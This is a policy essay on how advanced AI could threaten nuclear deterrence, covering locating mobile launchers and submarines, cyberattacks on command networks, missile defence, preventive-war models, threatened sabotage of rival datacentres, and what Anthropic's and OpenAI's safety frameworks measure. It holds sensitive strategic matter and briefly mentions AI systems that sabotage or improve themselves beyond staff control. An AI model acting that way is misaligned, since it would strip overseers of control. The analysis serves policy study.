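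AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts or aim at satellites, but Winter-Levy thinks it would most plausibly help through cyberattacks. A model very good at finding software flaws might help a state enter a rival's networks, disable warning systems or interrupt orders. Pimpale thinks an attacker is unlikely to gain outright control of such systems. He expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying the defender, citing how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds vulnerabilities.

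A delay could still be dangerous. Several nuclear states can launch on warning, firing their missiles after they detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If an attacker could delay the response for much of that time, it might destroy missiles in their silos that would otherwise have been launched. It would still face the other side's submarines and any launchers it had not found.

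AI would give an attacker little help against some parts of a nuclear command system. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon even if the attacker knew exactly where they were. States also run separate networks that use different frequencies and software, and some equipment may not be digital. These networks almost certainly have flaws, but defenders can also use AI to find and repair them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes AI-enabled systems as increasingly integrated with nuclear command. This integration could help defenders spot intruders, but it would also add software that an attacker could try to exploit.

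Testing malicious software is harder here than in ordinary hacking. The attacker can't try it on the real network, because the defender might mistake the attempt for the start of a nuclear attack. Instead, the attacker has to build a model of the network to test on, and its knowledge of such a secret system will be incomplete. It would also need to keep its access for a long time, which gives the defender more chances to notice.

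Even a completely successful attack on command networks might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose. These arrangements make attacking command networks less attractive, but they also move the decision to retaliate further from political leaders.

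### Improving missile defence

Missile defence reduces how thorough an attacker's first strike needs to be. In the example with 100 weapons, suppose the attacker destroys each weapon with a probability of 95 per cent and then intercepts each survivor with a probability of 80 per cent. Each weapon then has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that none gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 37 per cent. This again assumes independence, and that each weapon carries one warhead.

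Present defences fall far short of this against a large arsenal. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at one missile would stop it about 96 per cent of the time if their failures were independent, but the whole stock would then cover only 11 missiles. Lalwani also expects the system to work against a single missile but do much worse against a barrage. Winter-Levy writes that the United States is discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

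A missile defence has to detect a launch, track objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, predict their paths and hit them, all in less than half an hour. AI could improve the predictions and speed up the decisions. It might also tell warheads from decoys by combining data from several sensors, and help engineers design lighter and more agile interceptors.

But a model that recognises decoys needs good data on them, which a rival has strong reason to withhold. A rival that knew it was being watched could also alter its missile tests so that the model learned to identify decoys incorrectly. Decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors fired at them. To get past missile defences, a rival can also fire more missiles at once, attack from unexpected directions or use hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre in flight.

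Large defences also take years to build, so a rival can notice them before they are finished. If it feared they would work, it could look for another way to deliver its weapons. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles, which missile interceptors could not stop.

### Faster research and cheaper weapons

Much of the equipment an attacker would need is expensive and slow to develop. AI could make it cheaper and faster to develop by doing research and engineering. The model doing this work might never analyze a satellite image of a missile or break into a military network, so a test of those skills would miss its contribution.

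*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with submarines. In its hypothetical scenario, AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030, so the following decade brings a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines to serve for decades. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level planners would otherwise have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

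This is a supposition, not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues say there are few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. They cite the Microsoft chief executive's goal of compressing 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, but also a warning from the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan that AI could slow science by making it easier to keep using flawed theories.

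Making research ten times faster would require AI to speed up almost every part of the work, because the parts it doesn't speed up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). If sea trials took 20 per cent of the original time and AI cut the time for everything else to zero, research would go only five times faster. A tenfold gain would be possible only if trials took no more than 10 per cent. This limit could matter for undersea sensing, which depends heavily on measurements in real oceans.

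It is also unclear whether a century of ordinary progress would make submarines easy to find. The OpenAI paper mentions one possible route, in which AI helps discover higher-temperature superconductors that make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical outside the laboratory. Nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough. A submarine's magnetic signal also weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector a thousand times more sensitive would reach only ten times as far. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* argues that quantum sensors, which include some of these detectors, will not make submarines vulnerable enough to threaten deterrence. AI could also speed up research on hiding submarines.

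Even so, the example shows that reassuring forecasts could fail if AI speeds up progress. If the Australian panel was right about the 2050s and a tenfold acceleration began in 2030, the progress it expected would arrive by about 2033. Even if AI only doubled the rate of progress, a submarine that served for 40 years would face 80 years' worth of new sensing technology. Engineers can update a submarine's equipment during that time, but they can do much less to change the size and shape of its hull.

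Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been infeasible because the equipment is too expensive in the quantities needed. He thinks AI-assisted development could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites that search the oceans and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, while its rival still paid the old prices.

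Pimpale's main tool is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In an illustrative case where a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the defence loses a spending race. He says this would reverse if interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction might not be enough, because an interceptor would then cost the same as a missile, and the missile's owner would still have the advantage if each missile needed several interceptors or carried cheap decoys.

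The evidence for the tenfold saving is also incomplete. Pimpale cites an index that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about the same as real estate. Exposure measures how far AI's abilities overlap with an industry's work, not how much money AI would save. He also uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching what they sell.

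If AI reduced the cost of research, administration and sales to nothing, total spending would fall to between a half and a third of its present level. To reduce it to a tenth, the companies would also have to cut the cost of production by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that the price of components includes hidden intellectual labour. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, and the makers spread that cost over a small number of units.

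This reply has some merit, but an order for tens of thousands of interceptors would spread the research costs until they were a small part of each one's price. Materials, factories and physical labour would account for more of it, so AI would save less per interceptor unless it also improved production. Pimpale says his forecast doesn't depend on progress in robotics, which makes a saving of this size harder to explain.

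He acknowledges several of these limits in his longer essay. He writes that physical experiments would eventually hold research back, and he calls large-scale production of sensor networks the biggest uncertainty in finding submarines, because much manufacturing knowledge is tacit and hard for AI to learn. He still estimates that submarines could become trackable within two to four years if AI removed the bottlenecks in design and deployment. Stefanick sees no evidence that radar satellites can reliably find and track slow, deep submarines in the open ocean. Cheaper satellites would help only if those submarines produce a signal that the satellites can detect.

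### Arms races and riskier postures

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, because the attacker has to solve several hard problems at once with almost no room for error, while the defender only has to make the outcome uncertain. Many of the defender's options are cheap and do not require AI as good as the attacker's.

They add that leaders might not act even if the technology seemed to work. Lalwani imagines advisers telling a president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe them and then stake the country's survival on an attack that nobody had ever tried. Winter-Levy notes that when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. The comparison is imperfect because the United States had few bombs for most of that time. However,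 Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press, argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could cut deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to consider one.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's confidence depends on the defender having time to respond. If AI improves faster than the defender can adapt, the defender's weapons may be exposed for a time. Winter-Levy thinks that better analysis of existing intelligence could be especially hard to notice, because it requires no new satellites or missile bases. A defender can see a network of interceptors being built and start building decoys, but it may not know that another country's computers have become much better at reading old radar images. Geist has argued that some of the underlying problems may be too hard for any computer to solve, but Winter-Levy does not go that far. Both he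 and Lalwani want governments to take very rapid progress seriously, even if they think it unlikely.

They are also much less optimistic about stability than about retaliation. A country can keep its ability to strike back by building more warheads and decoys, but its rivals may then do the same. Other protective steps make accidents more likely. For example, launchers that drive faster crash more often. A government that fears eavesdropping may communicate less with its forces, and one that fears losing contact with them may let lower-ranking officers decide to launch.

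Launch on warning carries a similar risk. By Pimpale's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the American national security adviser, was told by phone one night in 1980 that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling President Carter when he was told in a second call that it was a false alarm. An American official said in 1997 that American policy was to retaliate only after actual detonations had confirmed an attack. Russia's 2024 policy, by contrast, allows nuclear use on reliable information about a massive launch of air and space weapons that cross its border, and a Chinese military document also describes retaliating before enemy warheads land. Pimpale cautions that nobody outside these governments knows what they would do in practice.

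A government could respond to AI's threat to its deterrent before a working system exists. Pimpale estimates that a new submarine would take five to seven years to bring into service, even if AI did almost all the design work, while a network that could find it would take two to four. On those figures, a government that waited for proof would respond too late, so it has to act on a forecast. It may expand its arsenal, prepare to launch sooner or threaten its rival's satellites. Its rival may respond to these preparations even if the network never works.

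*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the way beliefs about technological progress interact with actual progress over time affects the risks states will take when they bring AI into the nuclear domain. Pruet and colleagues add that a government can be calmer if it believes it will have time to respond. If it expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage soon, it has more reason to consider a preventive attack.

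China's recent nuclear build-up suggests how such fears can change a country's forces. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025 and could reach 1,000 by 2030. He reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly one reason for China's move towards launch on warning. China may also want a larger arsenal for status or for leverage in a regional war, and he gives no evidence that AI caused the build-up. But if fear of a first strike did contribute, China changed its forces partly to guard against an attack that the United States has never shown it could carry out.

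## When only one side has the most capable AI

Asymmetric access means that one state can use much more capable AI than its rivals can. A state that wants to find a rival's missiles gains most from AI when it has this advantage, because a rival with an equally good model could use it to check its own camouflage, design decoys and repair its networks.

### Where the advantage comes from

The simplest way for only one side to have the most capable AI is for it to be ahead in development. Pruet and colleagues note that the best models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time. If that continues, the first country to reach one important level of ability will also be the first to reach many others.

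More computing power can give a state an advantage even if its rival has the same model. The state can run more copies and let each one work on a problem for longer, so it can do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, but they leave the question open. They suggest tracking how much AI output of a given quality each country can produce, and how quickly its government could turn that capacity to national purposes. A country with a large capacity spread over many private computers might do badly in a crisis against one that had already connected its computers to its armed forces.

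A developer can also create asymmetric access by offering a model only to chosen customers. It can lift that restriction in a day, whereas a country without datacentres needs years to build them. Governments create asymmetry through export controls on advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes licences that record every sale and resale, and chips that can detect which country they are in. The paper mainly aims to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, but its example of smuggling is a shipment diverted from Singapore to China.

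Theft usually narrows the gap between the two sides. A state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, has its own copy, although it still needs chips to run it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that AI companies cannot currently stop theft by a well-resourced state, and rates their security at level two or three out of five. If nobody notices the theft, the victim may still believe it has a lead that it has lost. A rival can also narrow the gap through distillation, which means training its own model on the leading model's answers.

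### Why a state that is falling behind might attack

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would usually do better to agree on a division beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) explains why they may still fight. A rising state can promise to be moderate once it is stronger, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise. This commitment problem gives the declining state a reason to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

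In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion. This can happen even if neither side has misjudged the other and both agree exactly on how strong each is and will become.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that several kinds of war share a mechanism. Fighting breaks out when power shifts quickly and by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

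Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 in total, and a war would do 0.1 of damage to each. One of them is behind in AI but still has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting now. Its rival is about to deploy much better AI, which will cut that chance to 20 per cent. The rival could then expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, and it will not settle for less, whatever it promised earlier. The weaker side can get at most 0.3 by waiting, so it does better by attacking now.

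If the new AI cut the weaker side's chance only to 45 per cent, the rival could expect 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from a war. It could therefore leave the weaker side as much as 0.55, more than the 0.4 the weaker side would get by attacking. In general, no settlement can prevent the attack if the fall in the chance of winning is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Those costs total 0.2 here, so a settlement could prevent the attack if the fall were 0.05 but not if it were 0.3.

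The exact threshold depends on the assumptions. In Powell's own model, war destroys a fraction of the prize, and if that fraction is 0.2, the fall has to exceed 0.25. Both versions assume that the weaker side gets the best settlement its rival could accept. Fearon lets the rising state set the terms, which leaves the weaker side with less, so a smaller fall can lead to war.

Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. He doubts that this fear alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear probably made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to a state that is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual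 work. The essay concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of war before superintelligence is developed.

A rising state can sometimes remove its rivals' motive to attack by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon mentions the old European practice of compensation, in which other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them gain some too. Sharing a model, or the chips to run it, could serve the same purpose.

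### What a surviving nuclear deterrent changes

A war between nuclear powers could cost each side far more than a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over. Suppose a nuclear exchange would cost each side ten times that value, and a war has a 1 per cent chance of leading to one. This adds 0.1 to each side's expected cost and raises their combined cost from 0.2 to 0.4, so a fall of 0.3 in the chance of winning no longer justifies an attack. If the chance of a nuclear exchange is 10 per cent, the combined cost is 2.2, and no fall could justify an attack because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

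The deterrent also makes waiting less dangerous for the weaker side. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that fear of retaliation would still limit the winner.

Countries could still fight over a great deal within those limits. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war over it. If the United States lost the AI race, it could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory, but not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The country with the best AI could expect to win more proxy wars, and might start more of them.

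The weaker side's position is worse if it expects AI to make its nuclear weapons useless within a few years. An all-out attack is still close to suicidal, because the rival has a deterrent too. With a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear exchange, the weaker side can expect 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6 from a war, while the worst settlement leaves it with 0. War would make sense only to a government that considered life without a deterrent much worse than losing everything now in dispute, as some might. Goldstein and Salib imagine a single remaining nuclear power demanding tribute from other countries on pain of annihilation.

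They expect a threatened government to try other measures first. It might let more people order a launch. It might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile in a remote place, and a large enough detonation could cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences could not stop weapons that were detonated where they were stored, but an accidental or unauthorised detonation would become more likely.

### Gradual and abrupt progress

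The weaker side's incentive to act depends on how fast it is falling behind. Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario with two countries. The leader in militarily important AI can either race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The other country, which is permanently behind, can either wait or try to disable the leader's AI programme.

If AI improves gradually as countries spend more on it, the country that is behind would lose by attacking and could tolerate the results of waiting. That country has a much stronger reason to attack first if AI improves abruptly and soon gives its owner a decisive advantage. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, because better AI is also useful outside defence.

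Extending the worked case shows why speed matters. Suppose both governments value each year's share of the prize 10 per cent less than the previous year's. If the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 50 to 20 per cent within a year, the best possible settlement is worth about 0.37 to it, slightly less than the 0.4 it expects from war. If the same fall takes six years, at five percentage points a year, the best settlement is worth about 0.6. The leader is not strong enough in the early years to demand much, so the weaker side can keep almost everything for a time, which makes up for its smaller share later.

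Pruet and colleagues also consider "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. An otherwise unremarkable model could affect the nuclear balance if it were extremely good at detecting submarines.

Gradual technical progress can also have abrupt military effects. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with plans that contain a trap, where a move looks attractive until someone thinks far enough ahead. If a trap is visible only to a planner who looks ten steps ahead, a country whose AI improves from nine steps to ten can now avoid all traps of that kind. It can also set them for a rival whose AI still looks only nine steps ahead.

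Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. A model at capability level 30 might let its owner dominate rivals at level 15, even though no one-level lead would be enough. They cite an argument that diminishing returns make it easier to catch up than to push ahead. But they accept that AI that kept finding better ways to train AI could quickly produce a large lead. Nobody has settled which effect will be stronger.

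Supporters of racing see the payoffs as 4 for a country that races alone, 0 for the one left behind, 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. With these payoffs, racing is better whatever the other country does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race on both sides is worth only 1 to each, because it would increase dangers such as nuclear instability. This change alone does not remove the incentive to race, since a country whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case for restraint also depends on the claim that a country's own choice influences whether its rival races.

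### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A country that expected to fall behind could attack its rival's AI project instead of starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project, and because every state knows this, none tries. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the leading powers are already in roughly this position, since AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

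They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions, beginning with espionage and covert sabotage of a model's training and continuing with open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply. If those fail, a state could bomb the datacentres or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think burying the datacentres would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could interfere with it throughout.

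To maintain this arrangement, governments would have to make clear in advance what they would attack and why, so that nobody mistook sabotage for the start of a general war. They should build large datacentres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. Inspections could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site complied, to protect its secrets.

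One objection is that the threat has no clear trigger. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but there may be no obvious moment when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the rival has to pick an arbitrary point to act. Clear warnings and inspections would help, but only if governments agreed on which signs to look for.

The dangerous work may also go undetected. Pruet and colleagues warn that an adversary might find it essentially impossible to see advances made inside a small datacentre. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips, that satellites can easily detect undeclared datacentres, and that most AI companies are poorly protected against spies. This is a good answer when a state builds a large new datacentre, but a weaker one when an existing datacentre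 switches to a new task, such as analysing old radar images.

States could also be too tempted by sabotage if they would lose little by carrying it out. Suppose each side's share of a settlement equals its chance of winning a war, and sabotage would stop the weaker side's chance from falling from 50 to 45 per cent. The sabotage would let that side keep an extra 5 per cent of what is in dispute. If it lost the equivalent of only 2 per cent by carrying out the sabotage, it would gain by attacking, even though a war would not have been worth fighting. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways to cyberattack AI projects so that they need not bomb them. This might make each attack less dangerous but attacks more common. The attacker's losses would stay small only if the victim did not retaliate.

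Past cases give limited guidance. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did so. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities without starting a war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect as well, and the Modern War Institute has questioned how useful such analogies are. A submarine can retaliate after its country has been destroyed, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's AI can protect itself or give the rival an advantage. A state that thinks it is running out of time therefore has a reason to act quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody can currently protect a datacentre from a determined state. They treat this as a reason to expect little from racing, but they also list preventive war among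 the catastrophic risks of a race.

### One model with three possible distributions

Suppose a new model, tested on satellite images, finds nine out of ten mobile missile launchers and rarely mistakes other vehicles for them. Its test score would be the same whether one state, two nuclear rivals, or everyone had the model, but the effect on nuclear deterrence could be very different.

We can compare the cases using Fearon's analysis of first-strike advantages. Each state will attack unless a settlement gives it at least as much as it could expect from striking first. If the shares the two states need add up to more than 1, no settlement can satisfy both. The table uses invented chances of winning and again assumes that war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A reduction this small is realistic only if the attacker expects its first strike to prevent most retaliation.

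| Who has the model | State A's chance of winning if it strikes first | State B's chance if it strikes first | Shares needed by A and B | Can a settlement satisfy both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | 50% | 50% | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | Yes |
| Only A | 80% | 50% | 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 | No |
| Both, and it mainly helps them find launchers | 80% | 80% | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | No |
| Both, and it mainly helps them hide launchers | 55% | 55% | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 | Yes |

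Giving B the model does not necessarily make the two states safer. If the model mainly helps them find launchers, each can now gain by striking first and knows that the other can too, which is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own camouflage, equal access removes most of the advantage that A had when only it had the model.

The table probably makes war look too likely. Fearon thinks that first-strike advantages usually make a settlement harder to reach rather than impossible. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, they did not conclude that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes.

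If everyone has the model, these two rivals face the same possibilities as when only they have it, but more countries become involved. Every nuclear-armed state can search for every other's launchers, and a third country or a private group could publish the launchers' locations during a crisis. A group without missiles could do little else with this information. It could do much more with a model that was very good at breaking into computer networks, because it could carry out the break-ins itself.

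Much of the dispute about testing concerns this comparison. Those who prefer to assess the threat in context can point out that the danger depends on who has the model, which no test of the model measures. Those who want tests can reply that who has the model would matter little if it could not find launchers, and that somebody has to test it to find out whether it can.

### Whether wider access is safer

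Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states let a technology with both civilian and military uses spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm. They consider it debatable whether states should limit a technology that favours attackers but would cause only local harm.

They think AI often favours attackers, especially against power grids and other essential infrastructure, where operators may leave known software flaws unrepaired for years because they cannot interrupt the service. Nuclear command networks may have a similar problem, since they also have to run continuously and some of their equipment is old. Even if an attacker and a defender got a powerful hacking model on the same day, the attacker could then have a long time to exploit unrepaired flaws.

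Access is already uneven. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, gave its highest score, 58, to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail by about 12 points. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the same index, ahead of GLM-5.3 at 45 and Kimi K3 at 44. Chinese companies made all three, so the gap is partly between the United States and China, which are nuclear rivals.

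These figures do not show how many months the open-weight models are behind. The gap also changes quickly. The highest score in early September was 53, only about seven points above Xiaomi's figure. A general index is a poor guide to who is better at finding launchers, and armed forces may have models that no public index includes.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has deliberately widened the gap. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the model's full abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the British government's AI Security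 Institute had tested the model before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

The same model therefore gives different users very different abilities. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber restrictions through a programme called Daybreak. If trusted users find and repair serious flaws before others can exploit them, a temporary restriction could make everyone safer, including rival states that run the same software. But a rival government cannot easily check whether those users are repairing flaws or collecting them to use against its nuclear networks, and it may fear the latter even if the restriction has nothing to do with military plans.

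Governments and companies may also have limited control over how widely the most capable AI spreads. Pruet and colleagues note that if the important capabilities need far more computing power than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them, and other countries might fall ever further behind. If those capabilities turn out to be cheap, small groups could develop destabilising weapons.

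Wider access is therefore safer for some capabilities but not for others. A state that shares tools for testing decoys or repairing software gives its rival a better chance of keeping a secure deterrent, and so less reason to attack early. If it shares a model mainly good at finding launchers, it gives up its advantage but also makes its own launchers easier to find. Fearon's idea of compensation would work best if the leading state shared capabilities that help its rival protect its own weapons and withheld those that help it find other states' weapons, though the same model will often do both.

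## What current safety rules measure and leave out

Neither the safety frameworks of the leading American AI developers nor the main EU and Californian rules require anyone to test whether a model threatens nuclear deterrence. But they cover some capabilities that could contribute to such a threat, especially hacking and automated research. Anthropic comes closest to addressing deterrence, because it based one of its capability thresholds partly on concern for the global balance of power.

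### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, took effect on 8 July 2026. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could carry out catastrophic sabotage, and one concerns automated research. None concerns nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

A model reaches the research threshold if it can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Undersea sensing seems to fit the description, since a sudden advance could expose a rival's submarines.

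For now, however, Anthropic evaluates only research on AI. It expects AI systems to be strong in this field and calls it "more tractable to assess" than others. It also says that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. But AI research may not be a good proxy for weapons research.

Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress would also meet the threshold, which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, probably because of automated research.

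Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

The new rate has to be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate that developers sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic must also judge that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly caused much of the increase, and that the trend would likely lead to even faster progress.

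In the July version, Anthropic also explained that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research twice as fast as it would be without them, but good ideas became harder to find and the overall rate stayed the same. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development. This aim is much narrower than protecting the balance of power. A model could greatly accelerate research on sensors or interceptors without meeting either condition.

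### What Anthropic would do at the threshold

Anthropic recommends that once a model reaches the research threshold, its developer should be able to argue strongly that neither using the model nor stealing its weights would make anyone significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. That includes people backed by the most powerful states. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so a developer could read the recommendation as covering a government that uses a model to find its rival's missiles.

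But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself promises research into much stronger security, comprehensive records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and safeguards, and a published report that at least one outside expert will review. It also promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development until it can make the strong argument. That promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

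These measures mainly guard against theft, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals. They would do little to stop a government from lawfully using the model against a rival's nuclear forces. Better protection against theft could make that government's advantage last longer, because its rival could not steal a copy.

Anthropic could still consider deterrence without testing for it. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain how it chose the threats it assessed and describe any other considerations that affected its analysis. The policy allows Anthropic to discuss there which governments have access to a model and what their rivals might fear, but doesn't require it to.

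In March 2025, Anthropic added to its safety policy a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). The current version has no such threshold. Even the old one covered states acquiring weapons, rather than nuclear-armed states that wanted to disarm each other.

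### OpenAI's tracked categories

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three Tracked Categories, the risks the company monitors most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI writes a threat model for each, tests new models against it and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

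OpenAI's cyber category overlaps with the threat to nuclear command and control. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI warns that a single actor could use such a model to hack military systems, with catastrophic results. Its cyber tests therefore cover a skill that could help an attacker disrupt a rival's launch orders, but they provide little evidence of whether the skill would work on a secret network with separate channels and old equipment.

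The self-improvement category overlaps with the worry that AI will speed up military research. A model can reach Critical by producing a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI says it worries that its staff could no longer spot new risks in time or keep control of the system. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't mention the balance of power.

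OpenAI plans safeguards against two main routes to harm, malicious users and misaligned models. This resembles the division into misuse and accidents that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found too narrow. A government that lawfully uses an aligned model to track a rival's missile launchers fits neither category. One possible safeguard is to limit access to customers OpenAI trusts not to cause severe harm. A friendly government might easily qualify, and its rival might then feel more threatened than if everyone had the model.

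### Applying OpenAI's five criteria to a second strike

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Its framework does not apply them to nuclear deterrence, so the verdicts in the table come from an independent analysis. The verdicts depend on whether the outcome being assessed is the erosion of a state's second-strike capability or a nuclear war that results from it.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Erosion of a second strike | Resulting nuclear war |
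|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm | Partly | No |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about in the same way with the tools of about 2021 | Probably | Doubtful |
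| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy | Usually not | Yes |

The plausibility criterion sets no minimum probability, so it is enough to describe a path to harm. For example, a model could find a rival's mobile launchers, the rival could prepare to launch on warning, and a false alarm could then start a war. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence, but they accept that states' responses to AI could make accidents more likely. A path that starts with finding submarines is less convincing, because better software may not be enough to detect them.

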